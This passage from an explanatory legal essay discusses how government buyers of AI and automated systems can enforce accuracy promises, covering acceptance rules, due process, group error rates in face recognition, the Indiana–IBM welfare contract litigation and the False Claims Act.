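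The board therefore never had to decide whether the faults were latent. The Army's evidence was also unusually poor, since it relied on a declaration from an officer who took over the contract in 2018, after nearly all the relevant events. A better-prepared buyer might have done better on the same facts up to 2015. The Army's claim over 132 late sights survived, because a buyer that accepts late goods can still recover what the delay cost it.

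A buyer that waits little more than a year to revoke its acceptance can also lose its claim. In *Appeal of Standbuy Distributors, Inc*, Administrative Judge McIlmail (2021) applied the same rule to 111 laser range finders. By November 2018 at the latest, the Defense Logistics Agency had reason to know that the supplier was sending a Chinese-built model instead of the Japanese-built one it had ordered. The agency spent more than ten months trying to accommodate the supplier's request to change the order and waiting for technical advice from the Navy. It revoked its acceptance in January 2020. The board held that this was too late and that the agency could not recover the $49,096.65 it had demanded.

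This is awkward for buyers of AI, because a fair investigation of a group failure could easily take a year. Staff have to collect enough cases, establish the right answer in each and rule out chance. The benefits agency would be safer if it gave written notice as soon as it had solid evidence and finished its study afterward. The notice would name the defect and the broken promise, and state that the agency was revoking acceptance.

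Outside construction, the Department of Energy text requires a warranty clause to apply despite inspection and acceptance, so the buyer does not have to prove that a defect was latent. If the government did not specify the design, the warranty also covers the design's usefulness. The clause must state exactly which characteristics the supplier warrants. For the classifier, the supplier might warrant an error rate of no more than 8% in each of ten named groups, measured every quarter for two years.

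The supplier will charge for such a warranty, and here the suppliers' view has some force. An agency that turned the warranty down to save money did, in a sense, choose to bear the risk.

If an agency finds a fault before acceptance but needs the program at once, *FAR Overhaul* allows it to accept the program conditionally. The supplier must then correct the fault by a set date, and the agency should generally withhold at least enough money to cover the correction.

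### Rights that a buyer cannot sign away

The contract can settle what the supplier owes the agency, but the honest claimants whom the classifier flags never agreed to a 5% error rate, so the contract cannot reduce what the agency owes them.

The US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's property without due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their benefits. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much procedure the state must provide by weighing the risk of error across cases generally, along with the interests of the claimant and the government. A more accurate program may therefore justify a simpler process, but the claimant still has a right to notice and a chance to respond.

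Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced a program called MiDAS in 2013 to look for fraud. For about two years, the program also decided many cases without human review. The state later re-examined more than 22,000 of these automated findings and concluded that about 93% were wrong. Claimants alleged that the agency had seized their tax refunds without proper notice or a chance to be heard. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that they could seek money damages from the agency under the state constitution. The court did not decide whether the agency had to pay, but the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

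MiDAS is an extreme example, because no reasonable buyer would have agreed to a 93% error rate. But the legal complaint was about the lack of notice and hearings, so a claimant treated the same way could have made it even if the program had been right 95% of the time.

Discrimination law also protects people outside the contract. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, and an agency cannot escape that duty by agreeing on an error rate with its supplier. People who have recently moved house, however, are not a protected group. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2001, private plaintiffs under Title VI have had to prove intentional discrimination, so a disparity that nobody noticed may not be enough.

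An agency that has to pay such claims may be unable to recover the money from its supplier. Suppose the classifier flags 400 honest claimants, the agency stops their benefits without notice, and it later settles with each of them for $2,000, or $800,000 in total. The supplier can reply that it delivered the accuracy it promised, that the agency's acceptance was conclusive, and that the agency chose to stop payments without notice. The last point is often fair, because the duty of due process falls on the state, and staff could have prevented most of the harm by checking each flag.

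The agency also cannot count on a court to divide the loss. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an airline liable for paying women less than men had no right under federal law to contribution from the unions that had negotiated those wages. A buyer that wants its supplier to share such a loss generally needs an indemnity, a promise to reimburse it for claims by outsiders. The indemnity should cover unlawful results whatever the error rate, because a supplier that must reimburse the buyer only when errors exceed 5% could stay within that limit and owe nothing.

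## The third view: one overall error rate conceals failures in particular groups

The third view is that the supplier and the agency should never have agreed on a single overall error limit of 5%. An overall rate is an average, so a program can meet the limit while getting most of its answers wrong for a small group of people.

### What an average permits

An overall rate is the sum of the group rates, each multiplied by the group's share of all cases. If group i makes up a share wᵢ of the cases and has an error rate eᵢ, then:

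overall rate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Suppose the error rate is 3% for 90% of claimants and 23% for the other 10%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 2.7% + 2.3% = 5%. The supplier has kept its promise, although people in the smaller group are nearly eight times as likely to get a wrong result.

The same formula gives the highest error rate that one group can have under a contract's limit. If the contract caps the overall rate at t, the most extreme case is that all the permitted errors fall in one group. A group with share w can then have an error rate as high as t/w (or 100%, if t/w is larger). Under a 5% cap, the error rate can reach 10% for a group that makes up half of all cases, 50% for one that makes up a tenth, and 100% for one that makes up a twentieth.

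Those extremes require a program that is perfect for everyone else, which no supplier has. But a small group can still have a very high error rate when the program is merely good. If the error rate for everyone else is 3%, it can be 43% for a group with a 5% share and 100% for a group with a share of 2% or less.

A supplier may also find it cheaper to improve the easy cases. In the 3%/23% example, if the supplier cut the larger group's rate to 2%, the smaller group's rate could rise to 32% without changing the overall figure.

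The overall error rate also changes when the mix of cases changes. If the smaller group grows from 10% to 20% of claims, the overall rate rises from 5% to 7%, even though the program's error rate for each group has not changed. This could fully explain the agency's original complaint. With only an overall rate, the agency would think the program had got worse, and the supplier would blame the claimants. They could settle the disagreement by checking the error rate for each group.

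None of this depends on race or sex. The groups might be claims on paper forms or photographs taken at night. (The best-known medical example is the pulse oximeter, which tends to be less accurate on darker skin.)

### NIST's face recognition tests

Researchers have measured these gaps most thoroughly in face recognition. NIST tests algorithms that companies submit voluntarily. In one test, the software compares two good-quality portraits to determine whether they show the same person. A false match occurs when it classifies portraits of two different people as the same person.

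In *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 0.00003, or about one in 33,000. It then measures the rate separately in 50 groups, which combine five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Every algorithm in the table therefore has the same overall rate, and that rate alone would hide any differences between groups.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises the results as of March 2025. The top-performing algorithm had a false match rate of about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65, which is 358 times as high before rounding. Across the ten best algorithms, the false match rate was on average about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high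 for women as for men. False negatives (missed matches) varied much less.

Even one in 15,000 is about twice the overall rate that NIST set, presumably because NIST compared people only with others of the same sex, age band and region, who look more alike than random pairs do. A buyer who read "one in 33,000" on a data sheet might not find any group for which that rate was accurate.

The 358-fold figure is the ratio between the two extremes among 50 groups, and narrow groups such as West African women over 65 contain fewer photos, so the estimates are noisy. Mislabelled photos and differences in cameras between countries may also inflate it. The chief scientist of one leading face recognition company told the Federation that the gap between racial groups is only about 1.5-fold in practice. But the test uses good portraits, and there is some evidence that gaps grow when the photos are poor,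 as they often are in police work.

NIST updated its tests in September 2026. The leading algorithms changed, but the demographic disparities persisted, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026).

Gaps between groups do not seem inevitable, though. A summary of NIST's 2019 study, reposted by Explore AI Ethics (2019), notes that some highly accurate algorithms for searching databases had no detectable gap in false positives. NIST concluded that anyone who runs such a system needs to know how their own algorithm performs. A buyer can hardly learn how its algorithm performs for each group if the contract requires only one overall error rate.

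### The UK police database

Britain has published unusually detailed figures for a system its police use daily. Police search about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database, using software from Cognitec. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK interior ministry. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute, to test the software, and published the results on 4 December 2025.

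The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. The laboratory added one photo of each volunteer to roughly 180,000 custody photos, drawn in equal numbers from Asian, Black and white men and women. It then ran 3,513 searches for people whose photo was in the database and 3,914 for people whose photo it had left out.

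With no match threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, it also returns a list of candidates when the person is not in the database. In the table, a false positive is a search for such a person that returned at least one candidate above the threshold.

| Match threshold | Right person found, if present | False positives, all searches | Black women | White women | White men | All searches, weighted by arrests |
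|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% | 13.9% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Black women accounted for nearly all of the last figure, since the rate for Black men was 0.4%. By age, the rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

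The last column of the table applies the weighted-average formula to the laboratory's rates for six groups of men and women, weighting each rate by the group's share of arrests in official counts that the laboratory cites. Black women account for about 1% of those arrests. At a threshold of 0.75, a police force whose searches followed that pattern would have an overall false positive rate of 3.7%. It would meet a 5% limit even though 38.5% of its searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a wrong candidate.

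This is a calculation rather than an observation. The real database does not contain equal numbers from each group, and the volunteers' photos were better than most CCTV stills. The figure for Black women comes from only 60 people, so at 0.8 a rough 95% interval around the 9.9% runs from about 5% to 15%, though even the bottom of that range is far above the rate for white women.

The people at risk from a false positive are those in the database, who may become suspects, not the person in the CCTV picture. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the picture, so the choice of whom to search for affects who is wrongly listed. The laboratory found that this choice can matter more than the bias in the algorithm. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates when each group had an equal share of searches, but only 9% when searches were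 in proportion to arrests. White men's share rose from 4% to 29%. A supplier could fairly say that it controls the algorithm but not the choice of whom to search for.

### What the police knew, and the threshold they chose

Officials knew about the bias long before the public did. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Jones (2026) dates the laboratory's initial findings to March 2024. If Hanson (2025), in *Biometrics*, is right that the department agreed the testing contracts that same month, the findings came remarkably fast. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, and ministers heard in October. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, did not find out until late November 2025, and called this disappointing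 in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The National Police Chiefs' Council responded in 2024 by raising the match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later it reversed the change because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Council documents Wilding and Boffey obtained show that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would mean 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match each month.

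It is not known how many of those lost leads were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about seven correct matches in every hundred. But blurred or badly lit photos get lower scores, so a high threshold probably loses more correct matches in real investigations than it did in the test. The council's lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, said the decision "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm.

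In December 2025, the Home Office and the council refused to disclose the current threshold. But the Home Office said that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, where the false positive rate for Black women was 9.9% or higher. The Home Office said the software is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

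A buyer that behaves like this weakens any later complaint against its supplier. It knew about the group failure, had a setting that largely removed it, and went back to the old setting to get more leads. Under the American rules on latent defects, the buyer's knowledge alone would defeat the claim. A British court would apply different law, but the supplier could just as easily argue that its software produced no false positives at 0.9 in the test.

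Amazon made a similar argument about its Rekognition software. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had reported that the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress, disproportionately people of colour, to photos of people who had committed crimes. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, whereas Amazon's documentation recommended 99% for law enforcement. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the ACLU answered that a default setting should not be dangerous. Both points have some force, so a contract is better if it names the threshold at which the supplier's promises apply.

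The police and the Home Office rely on a trained user and an investigator to catch the software's mistakes, and both must look at every possible match. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But a police inspectorate report in November 2026 found that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and that officers relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says can run without significant gaps between groups.

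### Small groups need a lot of testing

Suppliers have good arguments against group limits, and the most practical one is that each limit takes many cases to verify. Suppose the agency wants 95% confidence that the error rate in one group is below 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. So the agency needs 59 cases from the group without a single error.

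If the group makes up 1% of claims, a random sample of about 5,900 claims would contain 59 from the group on average. The agency would need a sample of about 7,200 to be 95% sure of getting at least 59. The 200-claim acceptance test would contain about two from the group.

A test that allows no errors also often fails good products. A program that errs in 1% of the group's cases, a fifth of the permitted rate, has only a 55% chance of getting 59 right in a row. If the agency applied the test to 20 groups, that program would have about one chance in 140,000 of passing all of them. Allowing a few errors makes the test fairer, but the agency would need 93 cases to allow one error and 124 to allow two.

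The agency could instead accept the program unless the results show that a group is over the limit. This creates the opposite problem, because the more groups it checks, the more likely it is to find a bad result by chance. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A warranty covering ten groups every quarter for two years involves 80 checks, which raises the chance to 98%, and no sensible supplier would agree to pay damages on those terms.

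The usual correction divides the 5% false-alarm risk by the number of checks, which gives 0.25% for each of 20 groups. This keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 5%, but it also makes real failures harder to detect. Suppose the agency tests 100 claims in each group against a 5% error limit. The uncorrected test flags a group at 10 errors and the corrected test at 13. If a group's true error rate is 12%, the uncorrected test flags it 77% of the time and the corrected test only 42%.

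In the British police test, for example, the National Physical Laboratory made a dozen main comparisons between groups and decided that it did not need to correct for the number of comparisons. One such correction would divide the 5% threshold by 12, lowering it to about 0.4%. The gaps in false positives between ethnic groups, and between Black women and Black men, would still meet that threshold, since the chance of gaps that large arising by luck was under 0.1%. The overall gap between women and men would not, because that chance was 2.5%.

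### When fairness measures conflict

Mathematics also limits what a contract can require. Suppose the agency wants its fraud flags to be equally reliable for two groups, and wants the program to catch the same share of fraud and flag the same share of honest people in each. If fraud is more common in one group, the agency generally cannot have all three.

Suppose the program reviews 10,000 claims from each group, with 500 frauds in group A and 1,000 in group B. It catches 80% of the frauds in each group, and half of its flags in each group are correct. In group A, it catches 400 frauds and flags 400 of the 9,500 honest claimants, or 4.2%. In group B, it catches 800 frauds and flags 800 of the 9,000 honest claimants, or 8.9%. An honest claimant in group B is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group A.

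The agency could insist on a 4.2% false positive rate in group B as well. If the program still caught 800 frauds there, it would flag about 379 honest claimants, and 68% of its flags in group B would be correct, against 50% in group A. The measures are linked by this equation, in which p is the share of cases that are fraudulent, s is the sensitivity and v is the share of flags that are correct:

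false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

If s and v are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ, unless the program raises no false flags or catches nothing. Chouldechova proved this in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

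These results rule out equality on every measure at once, but a contract can still set maximum error rates for each group. The program in the example would satisfy a contract that allowed at most 10% false positives and 25% missed frauds in each group. Different base rates also cannot explain the British police figures. The laboratory calculated false positives only from searches for people who were not in the database, so the share of people who were in it does not affect the result.

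### Missing data and federal policy

A buyer also needs to know who belongs to which group. Many agencies do not record claimants' ethnicity, and asking for it may worry people or require a legal basis. Substitutes, such as the country of birth that NIST uses in place of race, are imperfect. The Federation of American Scientists also points out that researchers do not agree on how to draw racial categories, so two honest testers could group people differently and reach different verdicts on the same program.

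US federal policy has moved against one legal reason for measuring these gaps. Disparate-impact rules forbid some practices that harm one group more than another, even if nobody intended it. In April 2025, the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* told federal agencies to give such rules low priority in enforcement. The order is about legal liability, so it does not itself stop a buyer from treating a high error rate in one group as a technical failure. Still, a federal contracting officer might hesitate to write racial limits into a contract. A limit for people who have recently moved house should cause no such trouble. (EU law goes the other way and requires suppliers of high-risk AI to document accuracy for particular groups.)

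### Making group limits workable

The agency could do much less testing by deliberately selecting 59 or more claims from each group it cares about, however rare the group is, instead of relying on random samples. Ten groups would then need 590 claims rather than thousands. The British laboratory did something similar. Of its 401 volunteers, 111 were Black, whereas a random sample of that size from England and Wales would have included about 16.

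An agency that does this must weight the results before calculating an overall rate, and the contract should state the weights. In the British test, the overall false positive rate at a threshold of 0.8 was 2.7% with roughly balanced groups and 0.6% when weighted by arrests. If the contract had set a limit of 1% without stating the weights, the supplier could have used the 0.6% figure to claim compliance, and the buyer could have used the 2.7% figure to claim a breach.

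Pooling helps when a group is too small even for this. The agency combines the group's raw error rate with the overall rate, giving the group's own results more weight as they accumulate. For example, it might add 60 imaginary cases at the overall rate of 5%, which is three errors. A group with 4 errors in 20 cases has a raw rate of 20%, but a pooled rate of (4 + 3)/(20 + 60) = 8.75%. With 40 errors in 200 cases, the pooled rate is 16.5%. This prevents a handful of unlucky cases from triggering a penalty, but it also makes a small group that the program really does fail look closer to average, which is the problem group limits were meant to solve. The contract needs to state the number of imaginary cases, because a supplier would like it to be large.

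The agency can reduce false alarms by setting binding limits only for groups it names in advance. With three named groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% rather than 64%, and correcting for multiple tests causes far fewer missed failures. The supplier also knows which limits its price must cover, and can collect training data for those groups before delivery.

Naming groups in advance would not have helped the claimants who had moved house, since nobody thought of them until the complaints came in. To cover such groups, the contract could let the agency search the results for any pattern it liked, but a bad result would only entitle it to a second test on fresh claims from the same group. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a group without a real problem has a 0.25% chance of failing both. Across 20 such groups, the chance that at least one fails both is about 5%.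 If a group failed both tests, the supplier would be in breach, even though the contract had never named that group.

If the contract has no such term, the agency appears to have no claim under the Black Hawk ruling as long as the program meets the overall rate. The agency could argue that nobody buys a fraud detector expecting it to be wrong every time for one claimant in twenty. That is a reasonable reading of what the parties meant, but it would be far easier to prove if they had written it into the contract.

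## Whether agreed penalties excuse repeated failure: Indiana's welfare contract with IBM

Suppose the benefits agency's contract sets a clear error limit and a fixed payment for each month the supplier exceeds it. The supplier exceeds the limit month after month and pays each time. When the agency tries to end the contract, the supplier argues that it has complied with the contract, which let it either stay within the limit or pay.

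Lawyers call such payments liquidated damages. The parties fix them in advance, as a reasonable estimate of the loss from a breach, so that nobody has to prove the loss later. A central question in the lawsuit between Indiana and IBM, which ran from 2010 to 2019, was whether paying liquidated damages could substitute for performing the contract.

### The contract and its penalties

Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, had called the state's welfare system the worst in America. His officials wanted people to apply for food stamps, health insurance and cash aid online or by phone instead of meeting a caseworker. In December 2006, the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to set up and run the new system, according to Justice David (2016) in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*. The system used call centres, scanned documents and human staff rather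 than AI, but the contract measured performance much as an AI contract might.

IBM launched a pilot in 12 counties in October 2007 and eventually extended the system to 59 of the state's 92. Calls went unanswered and applications ran late from the start. In March 2009, the state sent IBM a list of 36 problems, and in July the two sides agreed on a plan to fix them. In October, the state gave notice that it was ending the contract for cause, which required a material breach. The state could have ended the contract for convenience without proving a breach, but it would then have owed IBM extra payments.

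The contract included key performance indicators for matters such as call handling and the speed of processing applications. IBM owed between $500 and $5,000 for each one it missed, according to Chief Judge Vaidik (2014) in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*, the Court of Appeals' opinion in the same case. Missing five indicators every month for a year, at $5,000 each, would have cost IBM $300,000. In the year before it gave notice, the state paid IBM at least $158 million, by the state's figures in a 2018 ruling of the Indiana Court of Appeals, so the penalties would have been about 0.2% of the fees.

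### Why the trial court sided with IBM

IBM argued that it had paid the agreed damages when it missed an indicator, and that state officials had praised its work. In May 2008, the head of the state's welfare agency told legislators that the state was serving more people, and faster, than ever before. In October, a senior official gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten in a satisfaction survey, and in December Daniels called the new system "far better than what preceded it". The state had also expanded IBM's work 11 times, adding $178 million to the price, which IBM took as further proof that the state was satisfied.

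Judge Dreyer ruled for IBM in 2012 after a six-week trial, but wrote that "neither party deserves to win this case", according to The Indiana Lawyer's *State must pay $52M over terminated welfare contract*. The state estimated that about 80,000 of a million applications were late over 12 months. But IBM was consistently meeting 19 of 24 indicators, and Dreyer weighed the delays against the state's gains, including less fraud and an electronic filing system. He held that IBM's failure to meet certain indicators was not a breach because IBM had paid damages "in lieu of performance".

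Some evidence supported this reading. Judge Friedlander, who dissented when the Court of Appeals reversed the ruling, quoted a witness from First Data, which checked IBM's compliance for the state. The witness said that a late month was "technically not a contractual breach" if IBM had paid for it.

Dreyer also reasoned that such small payments showed how little weight the parties had given to timeliness. This inference is weaker, because even the $300,000 in the example above would come to only $3.75 for each late application. It seems unlikely that Indiana meant to let IBM delay someone's food stamps in exchange for that amount.

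### How the Supreme Court reversed the ruling

The Court of Appeals found a material breach in 2014, and the Indiana Supreme Court also did in 2016, but with different reasoning. The Court of Appeals had asked whether IBM's failures went to the heart of the contract, and it used a list of policy objectives to identify that heart. Justice David thought this gave the objectives too much weight, because under another clause they could not add to IBM's duties.

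The Court of Appeals had also applied the usual legal factors for materiality, but this contract had its own test, under which a breach had to be "material considering this Agreement as a whole". The Supreme Court held that a contract's own standard for materiality governs. The ruling binds only Indiana's courts, but it cites similar decisions from Vermont and Arizona.

Friedlander had also wanted to apply the contract's own "as a whole" test, but he thought it called for exactly the balancing that Dreyer had done. David instead used eight measures of satisfactory performance elsewhere in the contract, including meeting the performance standards, passing audits, helping the state achieve its policy objectives, and the state's own judgment of whether IBM's work was satisfactory. The benefits that the state had received were not on the list, so he refused to weigh them against IBM's failures.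 Both readings are plausible, which is a good reason for a buyer to define a material breach in numbers.

The court relied on section 15.2.5(4), under which the agreed payments "shall not limit" the state's right to terminate, even though they were its only remedy for certain losses. No term made payment an alternative way to perform. IBM's payments therefore settled some of what it owed in money, but the missed indicators still counted as breaches when the state decided whether to end the contract.

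An agency that wants to keep the same right should copy that reservation. If a contract made the payments the buyer's only remedy, the supplier would have a much stronger argument than IBM had, and the Indiana ruling would not resolve it.

The contract also let the state terminate over a series of breaches that were material together but not individually, even if IBM had cured some of them. The court found no single failure serious enough on its own and relied on the accumulation. The state had to give notice within three months of the last breach in the series. A buyer that tolerates a year of bad results and acts only after a good quarter could miss such a deadline.

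The state's dissatisfaction counted only if a reasonable person in its position would have shared it. IBM's own witnesses largely established that one would have. One executive testified that he would not have been satisfied with the project's performance, and IBM's trial representative admitted that he had heard no evidence of good performance in 2009.

David treated the officials' praise as evidence about satisfaction, not as waiver by conduct, and found it weak. It dated from before 2009, and he thought it mostly compared the new system with the old one rather than rating IBM. The satisfaction survey is an exception because it did rate IBM, but it was a year old when the state gave notice. Opinion in 2008 was also mixed. That summer, the federal food stamp agency advised Indiana to delay the rollout because people were waiting too long for benefits, according to Government Technology's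 *Indiana Welfare Automation Project Experiences Growing Pains* (2008). The extra work was also weak evidence, because IBM was already the state's welfare contractor and the obvious company to ask.

IBM also blamed a recession, severe floods and a surge of applications to a new state health plan. The contract had a procedure for each. IBM could have requested changes because of the recession and given notice of the floods, but it did neither. The state had already paid it extra for the health plan. An AI supplier whose error rate rises because the mix of claims has changed could lose in the same way if its contract requires it to request an adjustment and it never does.

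### What IBM had to pay

If the state terminated for cause, the contract let it recover the cost of replacing IBM's services, which exposed IBM to a far larger bill than the indicator payments. In May 2016, Judge Dreyer found that the state had not proved any damages with reasonable certainty. The Supreme Court ordered him to withdraw that decision and hand the case to another judge.

In August 2017, Judge Welch awarded the state $128 million, made up of $125 million for direct losses and $3 million for consequential losses, which are less immediate effects of a breach. Both figures were the maximum under the contract. She then subtracted what the state owed IBM: $40 million for taking over its subcontracts, $9,510,795 for equipment and $311,096 for extra work. That left IBM owing $78,178,109.

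Most of the direct damages covered the cost of the state's replacement system, Hybrid, which put more staff in local offices and restored more face-to-face help. The Indiana Court of Appeals approved the award in 2018, reasoning that Hybrid was essentially a working version of what IBM had promised. But it agreed with Welch that IBM should not pay another $36.5 million for the salaries of new state employees.

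The state also asked for a cap of $158 million on direct damages, the amount it had paid in the year before it gave notice. The contract set the cap at $125 million or the fees paid in the 12 months before the claim, whichever was greater. The court refused the higher cap because the state had not demanded damages until it sued in May 2010. By then, its payments over the previous 12 months had fallen well below $125 million. If the state had demanded damages in its termination letter, the cap might have been higher.

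The Supreme Court upheld the award in June 2019. Justice David (2019), in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana*, wrote only about interest on the money owed to IBM and adopted the lower courts' rulings on the damages.

Justice Slaughter dissented in part. He pointed out that the state had first asked IBM to build Hybrid as a paid change to the contract, which would have made no sense if the contract already required it. He would have treated the added cost of Hybrid as a consequential loss, subject to the $3 million cap. If that cost made up the whole $125 million, as his opinion implies, the state would have proved a material breach and still owed IBM about $47 million.

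Slaughter also warned that suppliers would stop bidding for state work or charge more to cover the risk. He objected to the amount IBM had to pay, but accepted that it had materially breached the contract and that the state could recover the resulting loss.

### The accuracy limits that never took effect

The contract did include limits on error. One set of standards, called service levels, covered how accurately IBM processed cases and measured error rates more strictly than the state had before. But these standards applied only at a final stage called Steady State, when every county would be using the new system, and the project never reached it. IBM would also have had to pay half of certain federal penalties, including those for food stamp errors, but only at that stage. The parties agreed to bring 11 of the indicators forward to September 2008, but they did not move the accuracy standards.

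The court therefore never found that IBM had exceeded an agreed error rate. It relied mainly on late applications and the state's dissatisfaction. It considered accuracy only indirectly, through complaints in official letters about inaccurate data, wrongly sorted documents and people who had improperly lost Medicaid health coverage. When the state sent its list of 36 problems, IBM replied that 21 of them matched no standard in the contract and six matched standards not yet in force, leaving nine by its count.

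Officials still measured errors. Indiana's food stamp payment error rate fell from 7.1% in fiscal 2009 to 2.6% in 2010, according to WFPL's *Indiana rewarded for reducing food stamp errors*, and the state credited Hybrid. But IEEE Spectrum's *Indiana Threatens to End $1.2 Billion Welfare Contract* reports that the rate of mishandled welfare claims rose from 4.38% before the contract to 18.2%.

These figures evidently count different things, and the 7.1% is a statewide rate that includes 33 counties that never received the new system. IBM's departure also may not have fixed the problem for good, since the state's food stamp error rate was 9.77% in fiscal 2025, according to Indiana Public Media's *Indiana SNAP payment error rate rises* (2026). None of these numbers could prove that IBM had broken an accuracy limit, because the limit was not yet in force.

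An AI buyer could easily make the same mistake if its error limits took effect only at full rollout. A supplier that fell behind schedule would then delay its own limits. The benefits agency could avoid this by setting limits of perhaps 8% during the rollout and 5% afterward, and stating that both apply to every office already using the program.

The Indiana ruling also does not settle what happens when a supplier stays within the agreed rate. Suppose the fraud classifier errs in 4.9% of claims every quarter, under a 5% limit. Suppose also that the contract, like Indiana's, makes the agency's satisfaction a separate measure of performance, and the agency is unhappy because many of the errors affect people who have moved house. The agency could argue that meeting one measure does not excuse failing another. The supplier would answer that dissatisfaction must be reasonable, and that a buyer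 who agreed to 5% cannot reasonably complain about 4.9%.

The supplier probably has the stronger argument if the agency can show only dissatisfaction, since David accepted that dissatisfaction alone might not be enough. The agency's chances improve if it can also show other breaches, such as late reports or a missed update to the address records. Indiana never had to test either argument, because IBM had missed its timeliness indicators and IBM's own executives had conceded that the state had reason to be unhappy.

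## Whether knowing about flaws defeats a fraud claim

An agency that accepts a faulty classifier and complains too late may lose its contract claims, but final acceptance does not protect a supplier that committed fraud. The government can also use the False Claims Act, the main American law on defrauding the government, without revoking acceptance, because the Act applies independently of the contract. The supplier will probably reply that the agency always knew the program made mistakes and paid for it anyway. That reply is much more persuasive if the agency knew about the particular failure than if it knew only that AI systems make errors.

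### What the government must prove

Congress passed the Act in 1863, after contractors billed the Union Army for nonexistent or worthless goods. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A claim is a request for payment, such as a supplier's monthly invoice. An invoice to a state agency can count if the agency is spending federal money under a federal benefits program. According to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), most states have their own false claims laws, though some cover only Medicaid, the public health insurance program for poor and disabled people.

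The law firm Fox Rothschild explains that the government must prove falsity, knowledge and materiality, as well as the claim itself. A supplier acts knowingly if it knows its claim is false, deliberately avoids finding out, or recklessly disregards the risk. A false statement is material if it tends to influence payment or could influence it.

Suppose the supplier concealed a fault, and the agency paid $1 million in 12 monthly invoices for a program worth $700,000. A contract claim would be for the $300,000 difference. Under the Act, the supplier would owe $900,000 in damages plus a penalty for each of the 12 invoices. At $10,000 per penalty, the statute's upper figure before inflation adjustments, the total would be $1,020,000, which is more than the agency paid. The government also has at least six years to sue, far longer than the Army and the Defense Logistics Agency had to revoke their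 acceptance of thermal sights and range finders.

The loss can be hard to show. Granston, Fulham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The essence of the bargain* that a supplier may owe no damages if the government got what it bargained for, although courts have allowed penalties even then.

Private whistleblowers can sue in the government's name and typically receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered, according to the National Law Review. They filed nearly 1,300 suits in fiscal 2025, Gibson Dunn reports. This could matter a good deal for AI, because the supplier's engineers are the people most likely to have seen a program's results for each group.

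Whistleblowers may not always have this right. Three Supreme Court justices have questioned whether the Constitution allows private people to sue on the government's behalf. In September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit rejected one constitutional challenge but left two others for the trial court, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). The government can also ask a court to dismiss a whistleblower's suit, as it did in a case about Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, arguing that the suit conflicted with public health policy. The Fifth Circuit upheld that dismissal in November 2026, as Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Feds' Toss Of Relator's Pfizer Vaccine Suit* reports.

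### Paying despite actual knowledge

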